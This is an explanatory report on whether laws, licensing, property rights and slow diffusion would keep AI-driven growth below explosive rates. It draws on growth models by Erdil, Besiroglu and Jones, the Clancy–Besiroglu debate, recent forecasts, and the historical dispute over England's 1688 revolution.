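# Whether institutions and regulation would prevent explosive growth from AI

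## What explosive growth means and why some models expect it from AI

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, and the world economy now grows by about 3% a year. Some economists and AI researchers think that AI able to do most human work would raise those rates roughly tenfold. Others expect a much smaller increase. They disagree partly about the technology and partly about institutions, meaning the laws, property rights, public bodies, firms and established practices that govern what people may do and who gains from it.

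Suppose a hospital has an AI system that reads chest scans as accurately as its radiologists do. The hospital may still not use it. State law may require a licensed physician to make each diagnosis. The hospital's procedures may require two people to read every scan, and the committee that could change them may take years to do so. Or the courts may not have settled who owns the patient records the system was trained on, so no company will risk money on improving it.

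The hospital is invented, but rules like these are common. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu published in June 2023, covers many real ones, such as licences for medicine, law, accounting and plumbing, planning permission for buildings, and clinical trials for drugs. Clancy is an economist who studies innovation, and Besiroglu was then associate director of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. One idle machine has almost no effect on an economy. The question is whether thousands of such cases would together hold growth near its present rate, or whether competition and the money at stake would remove these obstacles.

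### What counts as explosive

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive when world output in some year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, a threshold used in much of this literature. The comparison with the earlier peak matters because an economy that lost half its output in a war and then regained it would show very high growth rates without being richer than before the war.

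Compounding makes 30% a year a different thing from 3%:

| Growth a year | Years for output to double | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Clancy and Besiroglu define explosive growth somewhat differently, as growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. For output per person, that means about 20% a year, which Clancy calculates would produce about ninety years of ordinary progress in ten.

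Growth theorists also call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising. The models described below produce this kind of growth, and its rate will eventually pass 30% unless something stops the rise.

### People, ideas and output

The argument for such growth starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a building, which gets crowded. The economist Paul Romer made this property of ideas central to growth theory. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, output should double even if the new workers only run exact copies of the existing factories. But the larger workforce also has more ideas, and each idea raises everybody's productivity. Output therefore more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

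For most of history, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output again. The economist Michael Kremer interpreted the long record of population and output as a single accelerating process, but the data for distant centuries are poor, and scholars dispute how well an accelerating curve fits them.

The loop broke around 1900. As countries grew richer, families had fewer children, so extra output raised living standards instead of increasing the population. Biology also limits human population growth to a few percent a year. Under these conditions, the theory predicts steady growth at a rate limited by the supply of people and researchers, which matches the twentieth century.

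Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the Erdil and Besiroglu paper, describes labour as likely the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows. Machines and buildings are accumulable, meaning that a country can turn output into more of them. If computers can do workers' jobs, labour becomes accumulable too, because output can buy chips and electricity. The AI workers then produce goods and ideas, which raise output and allow the economy to add more AI workers. This restores the old feedback loop without relying on population growth.

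Clancy objects that electricity, the chemical industry and the computer each transformed material life while American growth stayed at about 2%. Besiroglu answers that none of them fully replaced human labour, so people remained the scarce input. Clancy grants that AI, unlike earlier machines, can have ideas, and he does not rule out explosive growth. But he thinks it would take either automating every task involved in invention or automating tasks much faster than in the past, and neither has happened yet.

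### The condition for accelerating growth

Erdil and Besiroglu put the argument in an equation. Let Y be output, K the stock of everything that investment can enlarge, and A the level of technology, that is, how much output a given stock yields. Then

Y = A · K^β

The exponent β measures how much output grows when only K grows. Doubling K doubles output if β = 1, but raises it by about 41% if β = 0.5.

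Technology improves when people spend on research, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore make the growth rate of technology, A, proportional to A^(−φ) · I^λ, where I is research spending. The first term shrinks as A rises, so A can keep growing steadily only if I^λ grows at the same rate as A^φ. So in the long run, A is proportional to I^(λ/φ). The ratio λ/φ is the long-run return to research, the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1%. Below, r stands for this ratio, because Charles Jones, whose model of institutions comes in the next section, uses φ differently.

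Suppose now that output doubles and the economy keeps investing the same shares of it in capital and research. K doubles, which multiplies output by 2^β. Research spending doubles, which in time multiplies output by 2^r. Together, these multiply output by 2^(β + r). If β + r is greater than 1, a doubling leads to more than another doubling, and growth speeds up. If the sum is less than 1, each round adds less than the one before, and growth fades.

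Erdil and Besiroglu set r at 0.32, from an estimate for the US economy that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. Growth then accelerates whenever β exceeds 0.68. In an economy that depends on human workers, K covers only machines and buildings, and its exponent is about 0.3, the value implied by another calculation in the same paper. The sum of β and r is then 0.62, well short of the 1 needed for acceleration. When AI can do the work, K also includes labour, and the copying argument puts β near 1, which raises the sum to about 1.32. Land, energy or some other fixed input could therefore lower β a good deal before growth stopped accelerating.

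The argument's assumption that nothing outside the equation matters is weaker than its arithmetic. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that some historians and economists consider institutions more fundamental to growth than the number of workers, and that anyone who gives this view weight should be less confident that adding labour would produce explosive growth. They still find the basic argument persuasive.

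They also show that output can grow very fast without new ideas. If technology stays fixed and the economy invests in both machines and AI workers, they calculate that output grows by more than 30% a year when an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 multiplied by the saving rate to the power 10/7. They estimate the cost of an AI worker from the computing power of the human brain, about 3 × 10²² operations a year, and the hardware prices of the time, about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar. This gives $15,000 a worker, so the required saving rate is 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country. The result depends heavily on the brain estimate, as Epoch AI admits, and AI workers for jobs that need a robot body would cost more.

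### Whether the loop already runs in AI research

AI research is the first place to look for such a loop, since AI systems now help to build their successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether AI progress would accelerate even with no growth in human researchers or computing power. It measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of how AI models do on many tests. Raising the index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency (the same result from less computing). In the long run, 15% more AI research effort has raised efficiency by about 15%, a return near 1, compared with the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy. So if each point of capability made AI research 15% more productive, that would be enough to produce the next point, and the process would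 sustain itself.

The best figure Cunningham and colleagues could find is a gain of about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated their gain, which would make the true figure lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the researchers see plenty of evidence that the return has been rising. They do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

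Crossing it would not by itself produce explosive growth in output. AI might improve quickly at easily checked work, such as tuning algorithms, and slowly at messier jobs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the ability to automate research from the decision to do so, since slow adoption or regulation could leave humans in the work. They cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition helped to kill in the first three months of 2026.

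### Where institutions enter the models

Institutions can change the result in three ways, even though neither β nor r explicitly represents laws or hospital committees. All three occur in the hypothetical hospital.

Institutions set the reward for invention. Jones uses π for the fraction of output paid to people who produce new ideas. The calculation above assumed that research spending doubles when output doubles. A small π slows the feedback loop between output and research, and a π of zero stops it because nobody pays for research. The dispute over the hospital's records concerns this reward.

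They reserve tasks for humans, as the licensing law does. If law, custom or liability keeps a share f of all tasks for people, the economy still depends on human labor, which it cannot increase by investing more output. How much this holds back the economy depends on how complementary the tasks are, meaning how far a shortage in one limits the value of the rest.

Institutions and regulation delay the use of AI. The hospital committee may eventually approve it, and this kind of delay changes neither β nor r, but it does slow the arrival of the gains. A tenfold rise in output over eight years is growth of 33% a year, while the same rise over eighty years is growth of less than 3% a year, which would not look like a break with the past. If AI brings a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output without a lasting rise in the growth rate, slow diffusion (the spread of a technology into ordinary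 use) could keep growth below the explosive threshold throughout.

### How far apart the forecasts are

In 2023, assuming AI that does most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10 to 20%. The same year, Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds that widespread automation and then explosive growth would both happen by 2100. Besiroglu's two figures are roughly consistent, because in the debate he gave such AI about an 80% chance of arriving this century, and 65% of 80% is 52%.

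The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) provides a more recent number. In this wager, agreed in August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, the investor with the largest stake. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. The four-to-one odds imply a 20% chance of this, but that isn't either side's forecast, since one side presumably thinks the chance is higher and the other lower.

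Forecasts of growth differ even more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects fourteen of them. Among those from 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will add 0.15 percentage points a year to US growth, and the OECD projects that it will add 0.4 to 1.3 points to productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation, yields growth of 30% a year by 2035 on its default settings, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over ten years. The forecasts differ largely because the models make different assumptions about how much work AI can do. In GATE, automation continues until machines do most of the work. An International Monetary Fund study of Europe assumes that AI affects about a fifth of tasks, that firms can profitably automate 23% of those, and that doing so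 saves 27% of the labour cost. It estimates a gain of about 1% over five years. The study is also one of the few to account for institutions, and it estimates that Europe would lose over 30% of that gain if regulation halved AI's reach in the tasks it covers.

Forecasts published in 2026 still differ widely. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, give scenarios rather than a single prediction. These range from a modest one, in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual US growth by 2030, to an extreme one, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but call growth above 10% in the next ten to fifteen years "extremely unlikely". They think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline,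 and note that 4.7% a year would still double incomes in fifteen years. Wall Street does not seem to expect a break from trend in the short run. According to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026), the big firms forecast US growth of 1.9 to 2.5% in 2027, after 2.6% in 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and surveyed a group that included 69 economists. The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, where even "moderate" means AI that completes five-day coding tasks and runs laboratories semi-autonomously. Their median forecast for US growth was nevertheless 2.5%. They gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive. When asked to assume that scenario, they raised their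 forecast for 2050 only to 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1 to 7%. Among their reasons were that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity, and that businesses need time to work new tools into what they do. The respondents disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

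## What economic history says about institutions and growth

The feedback between people and ideas began long before living standards rose much. The world's population grew about fifty-fold between 25,000 BC and AD 1, so people must have been finding better ways to feed themselves. Yet they seem to have lived little better at the end of that period than at the beginning. Even in 1800, real wages in England were about the same as in 1300.

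One explanation for slow growth through most of history is that inventors need a reward for their ideas, and few could count on one. If that is right, a vast new workforce of AIs might also do little for growth as long as the laws to reward its ideas are missing.

Jones (1999) modeled this explanation in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* and simulated world population and consumption from 25,000 BC onwards in 25-year steps.

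### The model

Jones starts with output:

Y = A^σ · L_Y^β · T^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, L_Y is the number of people making goods, and T is the fixed amount of land. Jones sets β at 2/3 and σ at 1. Doubling the workers on the same land then raises output by 59%, so each worker has about a fifth less to live on unless better ideas make up the difference.

New ideas come from people who look for them:

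New ideas = δ · L_A^λ · A^φ

L_A is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ is less than 1 if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. Jones uses 3/4, so twice as many researchers find about 68% more ideas. The exponent φ measures how much old ideas help in finding new ones. He sets it at 1/2, which means that the same researchers find twice as much when the stock of ideas is four times as large. (Erdil and Besiroglu use φ for nearly the opposite, the speed at which ideas get harder to find.)

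As people consume more, fewer of them die. They also have more children at first, and then fewer once wages are high. Births and deaths balance when consumption is about $250 a year per person, in 1990 dollars. When a poor society discovers something useful, its population therefore grows until land is crowded and consumption falls back. In the simulation, the stock of ideas quadruples between 25,000 BC and AD 1 and population rises fifty-fold, but yearly consumption per person rises only from $270 to $298. Living standards take off only when new ideas raise consumption faster than crowding lowers it, and after that smaller families preserve the gains.

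Institutions enter Jones's model through π, the share of output that goes to inventors. Jones has in mind royal patrons, prizes and patents, but also property rights in general, because a patent is worth little if its owner cannot safely sell the product.

In this model π is also the share of the workforce that does research. Jones assumes that nobody owns the land, so all output goes to workers. Researchers together receive πY and the makers of goods receive (1 − π)Y. People can move freely between the two kinds of work, so both pay the same wage, and each group's share of the total pay must equal its share of the workers. If inventors receive 5% of output, 5% of the workforce is looking for ideas. Writing L for the whole workforce, L_A is then πL, and the equation for ideas becomes

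New ideas = δ · π^λ · L^λ · A^φ

So doubling the inventors' share has exactly the same effect on the number of new ideas as doubling the workforce.

### How much of the rise in invention came from the reward

The last equation is a product of three changing quantities, which makes it easy to say how much each contributed. Jones calculates them for successive stretches of history, relative to the years from 25,000 to 10,000 BC:

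| Period | Inventors' share (π^λ) | Population (L^λ) | Earlier ideas (A^φ) | New ideas a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 26.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 39 |
| AD 1–1000 | 6.9 | 19.1 | 2.0 | 267 |
| 1000–1500 | 16.9 | 26.7 | 2.3 | 1,027 |
| 1500–1900 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 2.6 | 3,834 |
| 20th century | 244.7 | 107.8 | 4.2 | 110,467 |

People produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the 20th century as in the first period. This increase is a factor of 108 from the larger population, multiplied by a factor of 4 from earlier knowledge and a factor of 245 from the rise in inventors' share of output, π. Idea production depends on π raised to the power 3/4, so π must have risen about 1,500-fold, from roughly 0.003% to 5%.

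The inventors' share and population contributed almost equally between 1500 and 1900. Most of the difference between them arose after 1900, because the contribution of the inventors' share grew more than sixfold in the 20th century while that of population less than tripled.

Jones then runs the simulation again without that last improvement, holding π at its 19th-century value of 0.4% forever. Living standards still take off, but more than 300 years later. He concludes that some industrial revolution was inevitable, at least for the parameter values he considers, but that the one that produced the living standards of the 20th century was not.

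In a 1999 working paper, Jones called the rise in inventors' share of output the single most important factor in the transition to modern growth. In the journal version (Jones 2001), he qualified this claim with "arguably".

Better institutions alone never produce explosive growth in this model. If π is 5% from the 20th century onwards, growth in consumption per person peaks at a little over 2.5% a year around 2125, then declines because the population stops growing and so does the supply of researchers. Jones warns against taking the model's forecasts seriously.

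### What the inventors' share really measures

Nobody knows what fraction of output, π, went to inventors in 5000 BC, so Jones infers it from population estimates. For each interval between two estimates, he chooses the π that makes the model's population match the data exactly. Where even a π of zero would give too large a population, he keeps π at zero and lowers productivity instead, as a war or plague might. Between 1100 and 1400, which included the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, the model's world economy runs at only about three-quarters of its potential. For the 20th century, Jones assumes a π of 5% because he wants a broader measure than research and development as statisticians define it, on which advanced countries spend about 3% of output.

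A value of π fitted this way also reflects whatever the model leaves out, such as schools, printing presses and coal. If the spread of literacy made researchers more productive in some century, population would have grown faster and the fitted π would be higher, even if inventors received no larger share of output. The model also assumes that people live longer only because they consume more, so a cheap vaccine that saved millions of lives in poor countries would be counted as a better reward for invention.

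The economic historian Robert Allen explains the Industrial Revolution by a cause that π could hide. He argues that British manufacturers mechanized because labour in Britain was expensive and energy was cheap. According to *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came*, a Progress Forum review of his book, the early steam engine wasted so much fuel that it was profitable only where fuel was very cheap. This explanation doesn't require a change in the law, but if cheap coal led people to invent more, Jones's method would attribute the extra ideas to institutions.

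Some of the fitted values of π are odd if read as a history of institutions. π is zero from 500 BC to AD 600, which implies that nobody in the world had a new idea during most of classical Greece or all of the Roman Empire. It is also lower in the 19th century (0.4%) than in the 18th (0.9%), even though industry spread across Europe and North America in the 19th.

The results also depend on φ. If old ideas help research much more than Jones assumes, matching the population data requires a π of as much as 5% around 5000 BC. Jones considers this implausible, given what historians know about property rights, and chooses a lower φ partly for that reason. His conclusion about institutions therefore depends in part on a prior judgement about their history. Still, π is far higher in the 20th century than in the previous thousand years under all four values of φ he tries. Something other than the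 number of people changed, but the fit cannot establish that it was the reward for invention.

Jones's model also cannot establish what made the reward rise, because he sets π from outside the model. If growing rich leads countries to build better courts and patent offices, some of the causation runs from growth to the reward.

### The dispute over the Industrial Revolution

Historians can study institutions more directly by looking at what happened when a country changed them. The most famous case is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament and its allies replaced James II with William of Orange and limited the Crown's power much more tightly.

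*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that constitutional limits on the English Crown prepared the way for modern growth. A ruler who can change the rules at will cannot make a believable promise, and people who expect to lose their property do not invest. The early Stuart kings gave lenders good reason to distrust them. In 1617 James I made the City of London lend him about £100,000 for one year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. His son Charles I then cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders were not repaid until 1628.

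After 1688 the English Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament, where many of the lenders sat. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, and independent courts enforced the agreements. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, mostly to pay for a war with France, but the interest rate fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. Borrowing so much more would normally raise the interest rate, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as much safer to lend to. Private finance grew as well, with trade in one class of short-term securities rising from £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s.

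The evidence that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 led to industrialization is weaker. North and Weingast admit that data on general economic activity are too sparse for a major test of their thesis. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson nevertheless made 1688 a central case in their 2005 survey of institutions and growth, arguing that stronger rights for owners of land and capital set off a financial and commercial expansion. Acemoglu and Robinson went further in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), which traces the Industrial Revolution to the Glorious Revolution.

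Angeles (2011), in *Institutions, Property Rights, and Economic Development in Historical Perspective*, disputes almost every link in North and Weingast's argument. His main point is that the interest rates they use are for loans to the government. These show whether the state repays its debts, which it could do by robbing its subjects. Returns on private investment are a better guide to how secure property is, because investors who fear confiscation demand higher returns. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that land and housing in England had returned about 5% a year since the middle of the 15th century, with no visible change after 1688. By that measure, English property was about as safe under the Tudors as it is now.

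Angeles adds evidence about what kings actually took:

- Before 1688, central taxes in England came to about 2% of national income or less, and no more than 6% with payments to the church. By the end of the 18th century the government was taking about 20%, so a powerful Parliament meant higher taxes.
- Outright confiscation was rare and fell on groups that could not defend themselves, such as the Jews in 1290 and the monasteries in the 1530s. Elizabeth I and James I sold their own land to raise money, which suggests that they could not simply seize other people's.
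- Private investors were already committing large sums for long periods. England had 6,082 mills in 1086. By 1500 printers were at work in 205 European cities, although a press cost between four and ten years of a craftsman's wages.

Angeles notes that if secure property rights had been enough to start the Industrial Revolution, it should have begun in the Dutch Republic or northern Italy, where private interest rates were lower than in England.

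Others have since disputed the evidence from public debt too. *1689 Uncovering the World New Institutionalism Created*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes two studies, one by David Stasavage and one by Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh. They found that the government's borrowing costs fluctuated widely until about 1740 as parties gained and lost power. The essay also points out that a strong parliament doesn't guarantee growth. In Württemberg, Germany, merchants and industrialists filled the parliament and used it to award themselves monopolies.

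Some writers agree that 1688 mattered for growth but reverse the mechanism. *The secret cause of the industrial revolution*, in Works in Progress, credits Parliament with untangling property rights that were too strong and too complicated, which opened the way for investment in infrastructure and agriculture across England. On this view, growth was held back because too many people had a claim on the same land. Similarly, people who expect institutions to hold back growth from AI could be worried about rights that are too weak or about too many people holding a veto.

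The critics seem to have the stronger case about private property in 1688. Returns on land and housing hardly changed, and they are a more direct test of the claim than government loans. North and Weingast's narrower finding, that a government can borrow far more cheaply once it has committed itself to paying, survives most of this criticism, although interest rates fell less smoothly than they thought.

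None of this settles whether Jones is right, because the dispute over 1688 concerns one country, physical property and the 17th and 18th centuries, while the jump in his π is worldwide and happened in the 20th. The evidence on invention is more relevant to his argument. Angeles cites the economist Petra Moser's study of the world's fairs of 1851 and 1876, which found that inventors had patented only 11% of the British exhibits and 14% of the American ones. Countries without patent laws exhibited as many inventions per head and won more than their share of the medals. An English patent cost the equivalent of $37,000 in 1998 money and was hard to enforce. James Watt used his to block a rival's better steam engine for a time.

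Jones can accept all of that, since π includes any kind of payment to inventors, such as what an inventor earns by selling a new machine for two years before anyone can copy it. Those earnings grow with the size of the market even if the law stays the same, so π could have risen enormously without much help from institutions.

Evidence from countries today is also inconclusive. Angeles reports correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 between income per person and the usual measures of how secure property is, but these measures rely on the opinions of experts and business people, who may be influenced by knowing which countries are rich. Two measures based on written rules, such as how long supreme court judges serve, have almost no correlation with income. China grew faster than any other developing country in the two decades before he wrote, while infringing foreign patents and copyrights on a large scale.

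### Whether the lesson carries over to AI

Jones's model includes only one way institutions could hold AI back, through the reward for invention. In the model, every idea reaches the whole world at once and no law reserves a job for anyone, so it can't be used to estimate the effects of medical licences or slow hospital committees.

Within those limits, weak institutions delay the take-off but do not prevent it. When Jones holds π at 0.5% for all of history, growth stays near zero for thousands of years, then rises sharply around the time of the actual Industrial Revolution. As long as π is above zero, its size does not affect the condition for increasing returns, which decides whether the feedback loop speeds up.

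That conclusion holds only for some parameter values. With Jones's numbers, a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by 1.5%. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32% from Bloom and colleagues. With that figure in Jones's model, living standards never take off, whatever the inventors' share, because crowding on the land narrowly outweighs the new ideas. The estimate comes from the modern American economy and may be a poor guide to the distant past, but it means that history does not prove the loop was bound to outweigh crowding. With AI, the condition for takeoff is easier to meet because land accounts for much less of output than it did in a farming economy.

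A delay can still be long enough to determine whether explosive growth happens. Its length depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which differs sharply between AI and people.

Suppose that an economy's institutions produce only 1/245 of the new ideas that good ones would, the full gap between the Stone Age and the 20th century. A larger research workforce can make up for this. It must become 245 times as large if λ is 1, and about 1,500 times as large with Jones's λ of 3/4, because extra researchers are then less effective. The years in the table were calculated for this report, using only λ and the figure of 245 from Jones.

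| Yearly growth of research labour | Years to make up the gap if λ = 1 | Years to make up the gap if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (roughly world population, 1000 BC to AD 1500) | 5,500 | 7,300 |
| 1.2% (world population, 20th century) | 460 | 620 |
| 10% | 58 | 77 |
| 30% | 21 | 28 |

At pre-industrial rates of population growth, having worse institutions delayed economic growth by thousands of years. If the number of AI researchers grew by 30% a year, the same disadvantage would delay it by 21 to 28 years.

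Even that exaggerates the problem, because nobody expects AI to operate under Stone Age institutions. Jones's counterfactual is closer to the AI case. Holding π at its 19th-century value cuts the inventors' share to about a twelfth, which delays the take-off in his simulation by more than 300 years. A research workforce growing by 30% a year would offset a cut of that size in less than ten years.

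The catch-up is less impressive than it looks because the 30% is only an assumption. In Jones's model the workforce grows when people eat better and more of their children survive, which doesn't require parents to own their children's future ideas. An AI workforce grows only if somebody pays for chips, buildings and electricity, and investors will do that only if they expect to keep enough of the proceeds. So institutions affect the growth of AI labour itself, whereas they hardly affect the growth of human labour in Jones's model.

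In the table, if doubtful property rights cut the growth of AI labour from 30% to 10% a year, the catch-up with λ at 0.75 takes 77 years instead of 28, and if investors stay away altogether it never happens. English interest rates suggest how strongly such doubts can affect investment. A data centre that earns 10% a year on its cost is worth building for a company that can borrow at 3% but not for one that must pay 14%, and the English government paid both rates within forty years. Once lenders trusted the government, they responded quickly. North and Weingast report that subscribers took up two-thirds of the Bank of England's first loan to the government within three days.

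People invested heavily in mills and printing presses under institutions much worse than today's. It probably helped that a miller could see who used his mill and charge them. An AI model is far easier to copy than a mill, and the law on who owns a model's output is still unsettled, so an investor in AI may depend more on the courts than a miller did.

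## The case that institutions will keep growth far below explosive rates

In Jones's model, institutions can slow growth only by paying inventors too little. People who expect growth to stay far below 30% a year focus more on the delays after an invention, when a product must get through trials, permits, retraining and committees before it changes what an economy produces.

All of them expect AI to be important, but they doubt that a rich economy could keep growing at anything like the explosive rate. Clancy thinks faster growth is very likely once firms use AI throughout the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, and the economist Samuel Hammond expects a large acceleration in science.

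### Many small obstacles

The disagreement between Clancy and Besiroglu centers on a model of invention that Clancy borrows from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Inventing something takes many tasks, from forming a theory and running experiments to working out how to manufacture and distribute the result, and all of them are necessary. If machines take over half the tasks and finish them almost instantly, but the other half still take as long as before, new inventions arrive no sooner, just as an assembly line runs at the speed of its slowest worker.

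Invention is faster if the people whose tasks were automated retrain for the tasks that remain. If machines of almost unlimited speed do half the work, each remaining task then has twice as many people and takes half the time, so the pace of invention only doubles. In general, if machines do a share s of the work, the pace rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). They must do three-quarters of the work to make invention four times as fast, and nine-tenths to make it ten times as fast.

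Invention also gets harder. Clancy assumes that every task needs 1% more hours each year to keep progress at the same pace. If machines also take over about 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, the workers they free supply the extra hours, and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thinks this roughly describes the twentieth century, when machines took over much human work but growth did not accelerate.

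That is why Clancy thinks explosive growth would need either complete automation or a pace much faster than 1% a year. His numbers imply that growth of 2% raises the hours needed by 1% and growth of 20% raises them by 10%, provided that each task gets harder with every advance and not simply with every passing year. Growth then settles at twice the yearly rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks, so for output per person to grow by 20% a year, machines would have to take over 10% of them every year. Growth would also respond slowly to faster automation. If the automation rate jumped from 1% to 10% a year, growth would take about 22 years to reach 10%, and by then people would be doing only about a ninth of the tasks they do now.

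Clancy doesn't think any single obstacle will hold automation back that much. He expects many of them to add up, each in some part of the economy:

- Laws require car makers to sell through dealers, builders to carry out environmental assessments, and makers of autonomous aircraft to get clearance from the aviation regulator.
- Crops take a season to grow, diseases take time to progress in a drug trial, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can learn from its explosion.
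- Many jobs leave no record that a machine could learn from. A robot might have to learn them as an apprentice does, and just as slowly.
- People still go to concerts although they can hear the best performances ever recorded, and many prefer a teacher in the room. They may also insist that humans make the final decisions in politics and the courts.
- Rival advertisers, political parties or companies fighting over patents could all buy more AI and end up where they started.

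Only some of these obstacles are institutional. Abolishing licences would leave others in place, such as the length of a growing season, so reform alone would not overturn Clancy's forecast. If he turns out to be right, institutions may be only part of the reason.

Institutions could also block the retraining that the model assumes. A paralegal replaced by a machine would need years of study to move to a task that the law reserves for doctors. If displaced workers can't move to other tasks at all, automating half the tasks doesn't change the pace of invention.

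Some sectors may face no serious obstacle, and Clancy accepts that progress in them could be explosive. But unless people want far more of what those sectors sell, the products become cheap and make up little of total output. An economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by how much people spend on each. If people spend half their money on a sector growing 30% a year and half on one growing 2%, the economy grows 16%. If falling prices then cut the fast sector's share of spending to 10%, the economy grows 4.8%, even though both sectors are growing as fast as before.

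When goods get cheaper, people spend the savings on whatever still needs humans. Hammond gives the example of coffee in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). Machines can already pour it, yet a Starbucks barista in Washington earned $17.47 an hour, compared with an average wage of $2 to $3 in India. Richer customers can afford to have a person pour their coffee, and the barista's pay rises with everyone else's productivity.

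The size of this effect depends on demand. People can eat only so much, so farming shrank to a small share of the economy as food got cheaper. Nobody knows how much housing or medical research people would buy at a hundredth of today's price.

### A century of steady growth

Clancy's main evidence is that US growth stayed near 2% as machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the people who once did calculations by hand. Companies could build as many of those machines as they liked, and the displaced workers moved to other jobs. Rising wages made automation more profitable, and the country spent much more on research, yet growth did not speed up. Clancy adds that the computing power used to train AI had grown about 100-million-fold in the decade before the debate, also without faster economic growth.

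The opposing theory also predicts steady growth up to now, because people remained the scarce input throughout the century. The record therefore isn't evidence for one theory over the other.

The history of automation shows that growth need not speed up when machines take over human tasks a few at a time, but not why the change was so gradual. Institutions may have slowed the process, or engineers may have had to design a new machine for each job, which is roughly Besiroglu's reply. American laws on licences, buildings and medicines changed a great deal over the century while the growth rate hardly moved, which counts somewhat against the view that those laws set the pace of growth.

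Clancy also objects that the proposed ways around his obstacles are speculative. AI might learn as much from many experiments at once as people learn from a long sequence. It might design much better experiments, or replace some of them with simulations. Governments might reform their rules because of the money at stake, or workers might lose the political power to resist. Clancy suspects that most of the ways these uncertainties could resolve would not lead to explosive growth.

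If each of the five guesses had a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right about 17% of the time, which happens to fall within the 10 to 20% chance that Clancy gives explosive growth. But explosive growth may not need all five. Three of them are different ways to get around slow experiments, and if any one of the three were enough, the chance that at least one works would be 97%. The number of open questions therefore matters less than the number of sectors with an unavoidable obstacle, and Clancy gives no figure for that.

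### AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton professor Narayanan and doctoral student Kapoor place AI among general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the car and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies of this kind. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they do not mean AI is boring or unimportant.

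The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is about the gap between what an AI system can do and what it changes in an economy. Narayanan's slide presentation of the paper divides that gap into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, such as a code editor. Some people start using the product, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, organizations, laws and habits adapt to it. The last two stages make up diffusion.

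Each stage takes time. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the essay, uses self-driving cars to explain why products can take so long. Developers needed data from field trials to train each new version of the software, so they could improve it only as fast as they could run the trials.

Diffusion can take longer still. In a September 2025 guide to their thesis, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that users' behaviour changes slowly but predictably. Reforming an institution requires many people to act together, and nobody can be sure that they will. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from not modernizing it has become clear.

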